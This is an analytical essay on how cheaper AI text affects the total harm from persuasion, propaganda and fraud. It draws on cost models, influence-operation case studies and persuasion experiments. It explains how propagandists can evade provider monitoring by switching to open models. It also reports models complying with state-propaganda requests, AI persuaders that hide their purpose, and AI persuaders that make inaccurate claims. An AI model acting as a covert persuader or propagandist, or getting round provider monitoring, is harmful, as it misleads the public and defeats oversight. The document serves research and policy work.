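# How cheaper persuasion and deception through AI change the total harm to society

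## What becomes cheaper, and what is aggregate harm?

Large language models, the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots, have made it cheap to write a persuasive message, hold a persuasive conversation or teach. They have made it just as cheap to write a fraudulent email or maintain a false identity. Economists call the cost of one more message, conversation or attempt its marginal cost. Columbia IGP's *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) puts the marginal cost of producing content at close to zero.

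To judge whether a society ends up worse off, and by how much, we need to consider aggregate harm, which is the sum of harm to everyone affected, including people no one targeted. We can infer little about that sum from a fall in the price of writing unless we know what else a campaign has to pay for.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, honestly or not. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits a person's biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Deception, which means deliberately causing someone to hold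 a false belief, is one kind of manipulation in this scheme. Much manipulation involves no deception. For example, a man may play on his brother's guilt to get a loan without saying anything false.

Persuasion and manipulation can be hard to separate in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often define manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. By that definition, the coach might not be manipulating a client who knows what the shaming is for. Researchers also disagree about whether intent is necessary. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, do not require it, because an AI system may shift beliefs that its designers never meant to affect. Their example is Blake Lemoine,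 a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient.

Adding up harm also requires distinguishing process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the injury that manipulation itself does to a person's autonomy. Outcome harm comes from what the person believes or does as a result. According to El-Sayed and colleagues, honest argument causes no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, good reasons may persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the diet may turn into an eating disorder. Manipulation always causes process harm, regardless of the outcome. A doctor who uses invented statistics to frighten a smoker into quitting wrongs the patient, even if the patient becomes healthier.

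*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured process harm and outcome harm separately, in studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The stand-ins were the number of manipulative cues a model used for process harm, and changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour for outcome harm. How often the model used such cues did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so a count of manipulative messages is a poor guide to how many people they influence.

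### From a message to a total

A fake invoice scam has five steps: making the message, getting it seen, being believed, getting the person to act, and collecting the gain. The fraudster has to write the invoice and get it past the spam filter to someone in the accounts department. That person has to believe it and then pay it. The money has to reach an account that the fraudster can empty before anyone notices. If any step fails, the fraudster gets nothing.

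Political campaigns don't always need every step to succeed. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, point out that some propaganda aims only to distract, by filling people's feeds with something else until an awkward story passes. Such a campaign can work without anyone believing its messages, and the quality of each message hardly matters, but people still have to see them.

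With these steps in place, the total can be written as:

total harm = (attempts × exposure × success × harm per success) + harm to everyone else − benefits

Attempts are the messages sent or conversations begun. Exposure is the share of them that a person sees or hears. Success is the share of those exposures in which the person believes the message and acts on it, and the sender gains as a result. Suppose a fraudster sends a million emails, a tenth of them reach a reader, and one reader in a thousand pays $500. The loss is $50,000. If the fraudster triples the number of emails while a better filter cuts exposure to a third of its previous level, the loss is still $50,000.

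The second term covers harm to people whom no one targeted and to people who saw through the attempt but still lost time, needed filters or worried. It can be much larger than the first. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or roughly a hundred dollars of cost to others for every dollar collected. Process harm also belongs in the second term, at least where manipulation fails, because it depends on how many people someone tries to manipulate rather than on how many give in.

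The last step in estimating aggregate harm is to subtract the benefits, which are large enough to matter. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people willingly pay for persuasion when they want to lose weight or learn a skill.

An estimate of the harm from AI must also subtract the harm that would have occurred without it. The difference is called counterfactual harm. If a gang uses AI to write the same letters it would otherwise have written by hand, and deceives the same victims, AI has added no harm. Counterfactual harm is hard to observe even for old campaigns. Goldstein and colleagues cite the Soviet operation of the 1980s that spread the claim that the American government had created HIV in a laboratory, and a 2005 study in which 27% of African Americans still believed it. That figure does not separate the people the operation convinced from those who would have believed the claim anyway.

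### Why cheaper writing need not raise the total in proportion

Suppose a campaign has a fixed budget of $1 million and spends $100 for each person it persuades. Of that $100, $5 goes on writing and $95 on attention, meaning advertisements, accounts, mailing lists and anything else that puts the message in front of people.

| What changes | Cost per person persuaded | People persuaded | Increase |
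|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100.00 | 10,000 | – |
| Writing becomes free | $95.00 | 10,526 | 5% |
| Attention falls to half price | $52.50 | 19,048 | 90% |
| Both | $47.50 | 21,053 | 111% |

When writing makes up 5% of the cost, making it free lets a fixed budget reach about 5% more people. Attention is the bottleneck, so making the other steps cheaper changes little. In general, if a step makes up a share *w* of the cost, making it free multiplies what a fixed budget can buy by 1/(1 − *w*). If the step makes up 80% of the cost, the multiplier is 5.

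The second case is plausible. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) singled out spear phishing, which means sending a fraudulent message tailored to one person to obtain money, access or data. The most advanced attacks took a lot of skilled labour, because the attacker had to pick a valuable target, study that person's contacts and write something plausible, while delivery cost almost nothing. If such labour made up $80 of every $100 spent, making it free would let the attacker catch five times as many people on the same budget. The same technology therefore gives a 5% increase in the first case and a 400% increase in the second, and a single figure for "the effect of AI on persuasion" would hide the difference.

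The example also assumes that the free message is no better than the one it replaces. If it persuaded 20% more of the people who saw it, the cost per person persuaded would fall to about $79, and the same budget would persuade about 12,600 people. Most of that gain would come from needing less attention, the expensive step, for each person persuaded.

Attention can also get cheaper. Columbia IGP describes distribution opportunities growing as production costs fall. A firm whose customers already talk to its chatbot has less need to buy their attention, and that attention can be substantial. Burtell and Woodside report that the Chinese companion chatbot Xiaoice had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020, and that its conversations averaged 23 turns a session, compared with nine in text messaging between humans. The $5 and $95 figures are invented, and the actual cost of exposure and the actual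 fall in writing costs would have to be measured.

### How senders, audiences and defenders respond

The fixed budget is the least realistic part of the example. When the price of persuading someone falls from $100 to $95, every campaign that values a persuaded person at between $95 and $100 becomes worth running. The number of new campaigns depends on how many were just short of breaking even, and in some trades the margins are very thin. Schneier, in a blog post also titled *The Economics of Spam*, quotes researchers who infiltrated a spam network and followed almost 350 million emails. Only 28 sales resulted, which would have brought in $2,731.88. At under $8 per million emails, even a tiny change in cost can decide whether spamming is profitable.

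Existing campaigners may also enlarge their budgets, since each dollar now buys more, but a party that needs only 10,000 extra votes can keep the $50,000 it saves. If the newcomers compete for the same audience, they bid up the price of its attention. In the example, a rise of a little over 5% in that price cancels everything the campaign gained from free writing.

Audiences adapt as well. People who have met a few fake invoices check the next one, so a smaller share of fakes succeed. But wary people are not very good at telling honest senders from dishonest ones, so honest senders are harmed too. Goldstein and colleagues stress that an influence operation can do damage without changing anyone's view of its subject, by leading people to doubt that credible sources are real. Wariness therefore lowers the first term in the formula and raises the second.

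Rao and Reiley say that spam would have cost much more if firms had not invested in filtering it out. But the filters also cost money that society would rather have spent on something else, and spammers adapted to them. Rao and Reiley warn that proposals to stop spam tend to assume that spammers won't adapt.

These responses have opposing effects, and the arithmetic doesn't determine their relative size. If attempts become cheaper, total successful fraud could stay flat while defence spending rises, or it could multiply in an industry where defenders are slow to respond.

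### Where the worry came from, and the sceptics' answer

Before today's chatbots, Brundage and colleagues, writing after a 2017 workshop in Oxford, expected AI to let more people carry out familiar attacks, let them attack more often and make more targets worth attacking. Attackers had always faced a trade-off, because generic phishing reaches huge numbers of people but fools very few, while spear phishing works better but takes too much work to send in bulk. Automation would ease that trade-off, and attackers might no longer even need to speak the victim's language. The forecast assumed that adequate defences would not develop in the meantime.

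Goldstein and colleagues applied the same reasoning to covert influence operations, which are organised campaigns to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. They expected cheap text to attract more propagandists and favour firms that sell propaganda. They also expected campaigns to become harder to find, since investigators often catch them by spotting the same text posted under many names. But they listed fake accounts and reach, as well as writers, among the resources that limit such operations.

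A more speculative line of thought developed on internet forums about the long-term risks of AI. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the period of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, suggests that the effects of existing persuasion through social media are probably overblown, and argues that evolution should have left humans hard to sway in a short exchange with a stranger. On this account, persuasion was limited by the supply of personal time. Friends and spouses change minds because they are around for years, which no campaign could provide but an AI companion could. The essay gives a 30% chance that companions with roughly the influence of a charismatic, opinionated partner would become feasible well before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, but calls the number very made-up.

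The main sceptical reply is about demand and attention. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that false stories were already abundant, free and mostly unread. Everyone has the same access to them, but most are consumed by a small, very active group of people who are strongly partisan or distrust institutions. More supply would therefore matter only if people were looking for misinformation they could not find. Better-made falsehoods would not change much either, because misleading content is so rare beside reliable content that its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance. In *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that getting a falsehood into people's feeds costs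 far more than making it, and that generative AI does nothing to lower the cost of distribution.

Election evidence so far supports this view. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and found that the outsized effects many had predicted did not happen. The argument from low demand is good for news but weaker for fraud, because people can receive fake invoices without looking for them. Simon, Altay and Mercier also say that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media. They expressly set aside chatbots that build relationships with people and later feed them falsehoods, a possibility they considered entirely speculative in 2023. The forum essay was about this case, in which the user already gives the chatbot their attention.

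## How much has AI cut the cost of producing messages?

AI cuts the cost of producing the text of a short social media post by roughly half if a person still checks every draft, and by about 95% or more if no one does. Almost all of the difference is the checker's wages. Running the language model was already a small part of the cost in 2023, and it has become much cheaper since.

### Paying people to write or to check

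Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared two ways of producing propaganda posts. In the first, an operator pays people to write them. If the hourly wage is *w* and a writer produces *L* posts an hour, each post costs *w/L*. In the second, a language model drafts the posts and a person approves, lightly edits or rejects each draft. This requires three more quantities:

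- *α* is how many times faster a person can prompt for and review a draft than write a post.
- *p* is the share of drafts that are usable, if necessary after a light edit.
- *IC* is the inference cost, meaning the cost of running the language model for one draft.

Reviewing a draft costs *w/(αL)* in wages, and generating it adds *IC*. Since only a share *p* of drafts is usable, the operator pays for 1/*p* drafts per post. Checking is therefore cheaper than writing when

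(*w/(αL)* + *IC*) / *p* < *w/L*

Musser's expected cost of a human-written post is $0.44, and the inference cost of an AI draft is about $0.01. Suppose that reviewing a draft is five times as fast as writing a post and that half the drafts are usable. Each draft then costs $0.088 in wages and $0.01 in inference. A usable post takes two drafts on average and costs about $0.20, a saving of about 55%. The two methods cost the same when *p* = 1/*α* + *IC* × *L/w*, where *p* is the share of drafts that are usable, *α* is how many times faster reviewing is than writing, *IC* is the inference cost per draft, and *w/L* is the wage cost of a human-written post. Here that share is about 0.22, so using AI is no more expensive than hiring writers as long as the operator reviews no more than about 4.5 drafts per usable post on average.

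The wages come from a few press reports about Russian operations. BuzzFeed News found job advertisements from 2014 and 2015 offering the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour at the Internet Research Agency, which ran Russia's social media campaign in the 2016 American election. In 2022 a reporter for the St Petersburg outlet Fontanka applied to a similar group, Cyber Front Z, and was offered $1.41 to $2.78 an hour, with a quota of 200 comments a shift. Older reporting on people who ran Twitter accounts implies that they wrote only five or six tweets an hour. Depending on how these figures are combined, a post cost between 6 cents and $1.91. For *α*, Musser had to rely on studies of programmers using AI to complete code, and settled on a range from 2 to 10.

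Because the inputs were uncertain, Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of them. On average, AI started to save money once about 25% of its drafts were usable, with 95% of the results between 12% and 51%. Nearly all of that spread came from *α*. For a highly reliable language model, the saving approached 70%. If 75% of drafts were usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Few campaigns are that large. Musser estimates that in its disclosures for 2018 to 2021, Twitter attributed more than 10 million posts each to only three countries, Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

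### Why monitoring deters so little

A company that sells access to its language model can look for propagandists and close their accounts. Musser estimates that each detection costs the propagandist an average of $6.84, the value of the half-hour to two hours a worker needs to get a new account running. If this penalty is *P* and the company detects a share *λ* of drafts, monitoring adds *Pλ* to the average cost of each draft. When the propagandist's only alternative is to hire writers, and 75% of drafts are usable, the company has to detect about 4% of drafts before the propagandist gives up on AI.

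Open models, which anyone can download and run unsupervised, make that threshold irrelevant. The propagandist leaves the monitored model as soon as *Pλ* exceeds the extra cost of putting up with a slightly worse one. With the numbers above, if 75% of the commercial model's drafts are usable and 70% of the open model's, that happens when *λ* reaches about 0.1%. Detecting more than that costs the propagandist nothing further. Musser estimates that if the best open model performs 90% as well as the commercial one, ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to a campaign of 10 million posts. (Elsewhere the paper gives $740,000 for a slightly smaller gap. That is more than its formula yields, but it is still only a quarter of what AI saves.)

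Monitoring hinders small campaigns more than large ones, because an open model costs money to set up. If the company detects one draft in a thousand, spending $600 to adapt an open model of similar quality pays off only after roughly 130,000 posts. Training a language model from scratch for $4.6 million would pay off only after about 410 million posts, so Musser saw little reason for even a state to do it.

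### What has changed since 2023

In 2023 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of text generated by GPT-4. A token is a word or part of a word. OpenAI's price list as of late November 2026, *Flagship models*, lists its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $40 per million tokens of output and $8 per million of input, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $10 and $2. OpenAI's cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.50 for output and $0.10 for input. At Luna's output price, generating a typical 40-token post costs two thousandths of a cent.

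Much of the fall is recent. Woolf (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that Luna's predecessor came out in June 2026 at $6 per million output tokens. OpenAI cut that to $1.20 in July, then roughly halved it with the new version in September. Competition partly explains the cuts, since customers can easily switch between language models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released an open model in April at $0.28.

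In Musser's formula, however, cheaper tokens barely lower the cost as long as someone reviews the drafts. Inference made up a tenth of the cost of each draft in the example, so making it free would lower the total by only a tenth. Removing the reviewer lowers the cost far more. The last two rows of the table show a hypothetical case in which the language model writes each draft in one request and checks it in another. Each request involves 500 tokens of input and 40 of output, and half the drafts still fail.

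| How the post gets made | Cost per usable post | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes it | $0.44 | – |
| A person checks AI drafts, at 2023 inference costs | $0.20 | 55% |
| A person checks AI drafts, with free inference | $0.18 | 60% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra writes and checks | $0.02 | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna writes and checks | $0.0003 | 99.9% |

In 2023 Musser expected few operators to publish AI-written messages without reviewing them, except in campaigns that only aim to distract. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, have since made skipping review much easier. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) describes small open models that run on ordinary hardware and pose as people with fixed political views, with minimal human intervention. At least one real operation seems to have reviewed very little of its output. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and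 colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet and adopted OpenAI's GPT-3 in September 2023. Some of its articles still contained notes from the language model that an attentive editor would have deleted, including one explaining that the text took a cynical tone towards the American government and NATO.

After DC Weekly began using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day, and in a survey experiment they were as persuasive as the earlier ones. Wack and colleagues could not observe what the operation spent, or rule out that something else changed at the same time. The site had previously copied its articles almost word for word from other outlets, which costs next to nothing, so AI did not replace paid writers. It gave the site original wording, a slant of its choosing and a wider range of topics. For operations like this one, $0.44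 a post overstates what they paid before AI.

Without review, bad drafts also get published, a drawback the formula omits. The leaked notes helped researchers establish when DC Weekly started using AI and what its operators asked for.

The usable share *p* now depends more on whether a language model complies with the request than on whether it can write a decent post. For *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 language models to write posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources, without saying where the claims came from. The share of responses that passed the claim on intact, or made it more harmful, ranged from 9% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91% for Mistral's Ministral 14B. Thirteen of the 17 models did so at least 44% of the time, well above Musser's average break-even point. Propagandists can choose any of these models,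 so the cautious ones do little to limit them. Software can also easily detect and discard refusals, but subtle changes to the message are harder to catch without a reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrote a post every time but toned the claim down in 35% of cases.

Longer texts have become cheaper too. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) compares the monthly cost of producing ten fake news articles a day. A Chinese content service would charge about $4,500, while Google's Gemini would cost $0.30, excluding human labour. If a reviewer on $5.47 an hour, the middle of Musser's range, spent three minutes on each article, the monthly cost with Gemini would rise to about $82, still 98% less than the service charges.

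Costs rise again when an agent has to do research before it writes. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), generating 360 financial memos of about a thousand words cost $543 with GPT-5.5 ($1.51 per memo) and $16 with a cheap Chinese model (4 cents per memo). At GPT-5.5's price of $30 per million output tokens, the text of each memo would account for only about 5 cents, so most of the $1.51 presumably paid for reading and working through the source material. A fraudster who already has the victim's details can avoid most of that research cost, and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a cost of under one cent per tailored message.

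AI has cut the cost of spoken conversation much less than the cost of text. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for live voice, or $3 an hour, which is within the range of wages that Russian operations paid their staff. A human caller in a low-wage country may still cost less than the AI.

### Why persuasion took so much labour

Reviewed AI drafts save money only because checking a message is faster than writing one. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect checking to be faster for persuasion in general. It considers a sender who knows a set of facts *F* and wants to raise someone's belief in a claim *E* to at least a threshold *t* by choosing which facts to mention. The formal question is whether *F* has a subset *R* for which Pr(*E* | *R*) ≥ *t*.

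A sender with thirty facts can choose from more than a billion selections of them, and can't judge each fact separately, because any fact can change what the others mean. If a man bought a knife the day before a stabbing, that counts against him until the jury learns that he had just started work as a chef. Checking one selection is much easier, because the sender takes all the possibilities that fit the chosen facts and works out in what share of them the claim is true.

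Wojtowicz's result is that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but no one knows a method that finds an answer quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. To see why the search is hard, suppose that each fact rules out some alternatives to the claim but also weakens the claim a little. The sender then needs to rule out all the alternatives with as few facts as possible. This is the set cover problem, a standard example of a hard search. (The printed proof uses a related problem, exact cover, and contains a slip: it treats sets with no member common to all of them as if no two of them overlapped. The argument from set cover leads to the same conclusion.)

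Following an argument takes far less work than finding it. That would explain why law, advertising and politics employ so many skilled people, and why an argument built entirely from public facts can change the mind of someone who could have put it together themselves.

If persuasion was expensive because senders had to search for the right facts to present, AI should lower costs most where a good case is hard to assemble, as in litigation or a pitch to one particular investor. It should matter less where a sender can simply cherry-pick, for example by reporting only the highest measurements to exaggerate an average. Much propaganda is probably this easy, and the Internet Research Agency mostly paid people to type messages. AI does not make the hard cases easy, because each extra fact doubles the number of possible selections. A sender who tries them all and gets ten times as much computing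 for the same money can handle only about three more facts. But the theorem is about the worst case, and everyday persuasion may be much easier.

The quick check also works only if the sender knows what the audience already believes, and learning this may require testing messages on people. The check doesn't show whether the message is true, and verifying that can cost far more than writing the message. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), the cheapest language models produced a false article for about 0.1 cents, while checking it with an AI fact-checker cost more than 20 cents, mostly for web searches. When more expensive models wrote the articles, the gap narrowed, but checking still cost several times as much as writing.

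### Accounts, distribution and audience

These figures cover only the text. Musser notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than writing for it, but leaves out that cost by assuming a propaganda outlet that already has its accounts and channels. Quelle and colleagues cite leaked documents that suggest Russia spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on digital influence. If the annual budget were $300 million, saving $3 million on 10 million posts would free up 1% of it.

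Making text cheaper to produce also doesn't guarantee that people will read it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned accounts that promoted a fake think tank supposedly based in Israel. The operators built a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that rated Russia favourably, but they seem to have reached few people. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes another Russian operation, which ran a sham research centre in Latin America. The operation used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but it still recruited local researchers, apparently without telling them who they were working for, and they seem to have produced much of what the centre published.

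## How persuasive is AI once someone is paying attention?

In text conversations lasting about 15 minutes, leading language models of 2025 and 2026 moved attentive strangers by about 13 points on a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, compared with 8 to 10 points for the best human persuaders. Most of the effect disappeared within a year. These figures belong to the success term in the formula for total harm, and they come from experiments in which the researchers paid for the exposure.

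### AI against laypeople, canvassers and debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with unusually strong human persuaders. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, and preregistered their plans before collecting data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner and then rated it again. The researchers assigned partners at random and didn't tell participants whether theirs was a human or an AI. The persuasive effect is the change in rating compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

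The human persuaders were skilled and motivated. One group had come through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

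| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at each point. The last row of the table compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment. By that comparison, they trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching rather than 4.6, so the gap narrowed by about two points. The debaters improved by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

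The 13 points are an average shift, not the share of people who changed sides. Among participants who opposed the proposal at the start, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. None of the 275 humans did better than the AI's average. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points.

How much persuasion AI adds depends on what it replaces. A campaign gains about 6 points per conversation if it swaps its canvassers for AI, and the full 13 if it could never have afforded canvassers.

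### Winning by volume

In the first experiment, debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version that wrote about 55 words per reply and waited 92 seconds on average before sending each one. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. People exchanged as many messages with the slowed AI as with the normal one, so shorter conversations can't explain the drop.

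The normal AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation and a coached debater fewer than 300. The number of checkable factual claims seems to be what matters in all that text. The normal AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

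But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, to only four or five per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive, so each of the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average. The test also changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. Long, instant replies might work partly by leaving people less time to think of objections. The researchers had also disabled pasting to stop humans from borrowing AI text, so a campaign worker with a file of prepared answers might do better than these debaters.

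An earlier and larger set of experiments had already pointed to information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They varied one feature at a time:

| What changed | Gain in persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
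| A newer version of GPT-4o, trained differently but about the same size | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Using personal information produced only a small gain, although much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns tailored messages. The written message in the first row had an effect of about 7 points, so most of the effect did not require a conversation.

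The same experiments suggest that persuasive AI won't be limited to a few companies. The researchers had a small open model generate at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and trained a second model to pick the one it predicted would persuade the participant most. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist can therefore switch from a monitored commercial model to an open one without losing much persuasiveness.

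### Persuasion and accuracy

AI also makes more errors when it makes more claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points. About 30% of the claims it made were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across their experiments.

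This doesn't mean that lying persuades better than telling the truth. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. After they accounted for the total number of claims, the number of false ones made no detectable difference to persuasiveness. The errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims so fast.

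But audiences did not penalise the errors either. In the 2026 experiments with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the participant's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned something from false claims just as often as from true ones. A sender who cares only about results therefore has little reason to pay for fact-checking, which VEX-Bench showed can cost far more than generating the text.

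A rule that AI must be accurate would probably do little to make an honest campaign less persuasive, since fabrication did not help. It would have a larger effect when the facts are against the sender. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it, but became much worse at strengthening it when told to give only accurate information.

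Telling models to stick to facts doesn't always work. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) gave their models this instruction, and the models still made inaccurate claims, more for some positions than for others. In comments quoted by Nature Asia (2025), the political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attributed this to imbalances in the information the models draw on.

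### Elections, and why earlier studies found a tie

Views on policy proposals are easier to shift than loyalty to a candidate, because many people have never thought much about the proposals. Lin and colleagues tested the harder case, candidate loyalty, in an experiment described in Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Similar experiments followed around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

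Lin and colleagues report larger effects on candidate preference than studies usually find for video advertisements. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that AI moved opposition voters by 10 points or more in many cases across these experiments and the 2025 British ones. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect did not depend on hiding that aim.

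Older research did not find that AI was more persuasive than humans. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, who pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and humans were about equally good at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, and AI was worse at changing intentions. These results most likely differ from recent ones because the technology was older. A meta-analysis published in 2023 could include hardly any work on today's language models, and this one covered such things as AI newscasts and simpler chat programs. Those programs could not produce dozens of relevant claims on any subject at will, an ability that seems to explain AI's recent advantage.

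Experiments with newer models have had mixed results. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored messages nor interactive conversations were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The finding on tailoring is consistent with the British experiments, where the gain was 0.4 points, which a smaller study would easily miss. The finding on conversations conflicts with the British results. This may be because the British experiments had far more participants and some of their models were instructed to present a lot of evidence.

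The other studies agree, but they are also less independent of one another than they look. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, was behind both British projects described so far, and several researchers worked on both. Two of the election researchers, Hause Lin and David Rand, also worked on the 2025 British experiments.

### When people know it is an AI, and when it speaks

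Telling people that they were talking to an AI made them easier to persuade in experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026). Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner they believed to be either a human or an AI. An AI wrote the replies in both cases. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine.

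This might not carry over to topics people care about, where they may suspect the AI of taking sides. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that such suspicion made ChatGPT less persuasive when it argued against people's misconceptions about economics.

All these conversations took place in writing. In an experiment published in *PNAS* in late 2026, AI agents held live phone conversations with about 4,300 Americans about spending on either national defence or aid to the poor. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive overall, according to Dolan (2026), *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*. Female voices did worse when they took positions that clashed with stereotypes about women, according to the researchers' own summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*. The experiment shows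 that AI can hold thousands of such calls, but it wasn't designed to compare AI with human callers.

AI's advantage may well be smaller on the phone. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply would take about two minutes, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. Speech would limit AI to roughly the human pace at which it lost its lead over the debaters.

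### From opinions to signatures and donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can also get people to act, in this case by signing real petitions on subjects ranging from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. The 14,779 participants, all British adults, talked for about seven minutes with an AI instructed to hide its purpose and were then asked to sign. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral conversation.

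The AI increased signatures most, by 23.7 points, when it could combine several techniques, such as stirring up emotion, getting people to commit step by step and helping them plan exactly when and how to act. Telling it to give facts about the issue produced the smallest increase, 16.2 points, even though this changed opinions more than most other approaches. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the petition but had not got round to signing it, whereas opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support it.

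Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much an approach changed opinions and how much it increased signing. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the second study compared only eight approaches, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant. Still, the results give reason not to treat a 13-point change in opinion as a forecast of what people will do.

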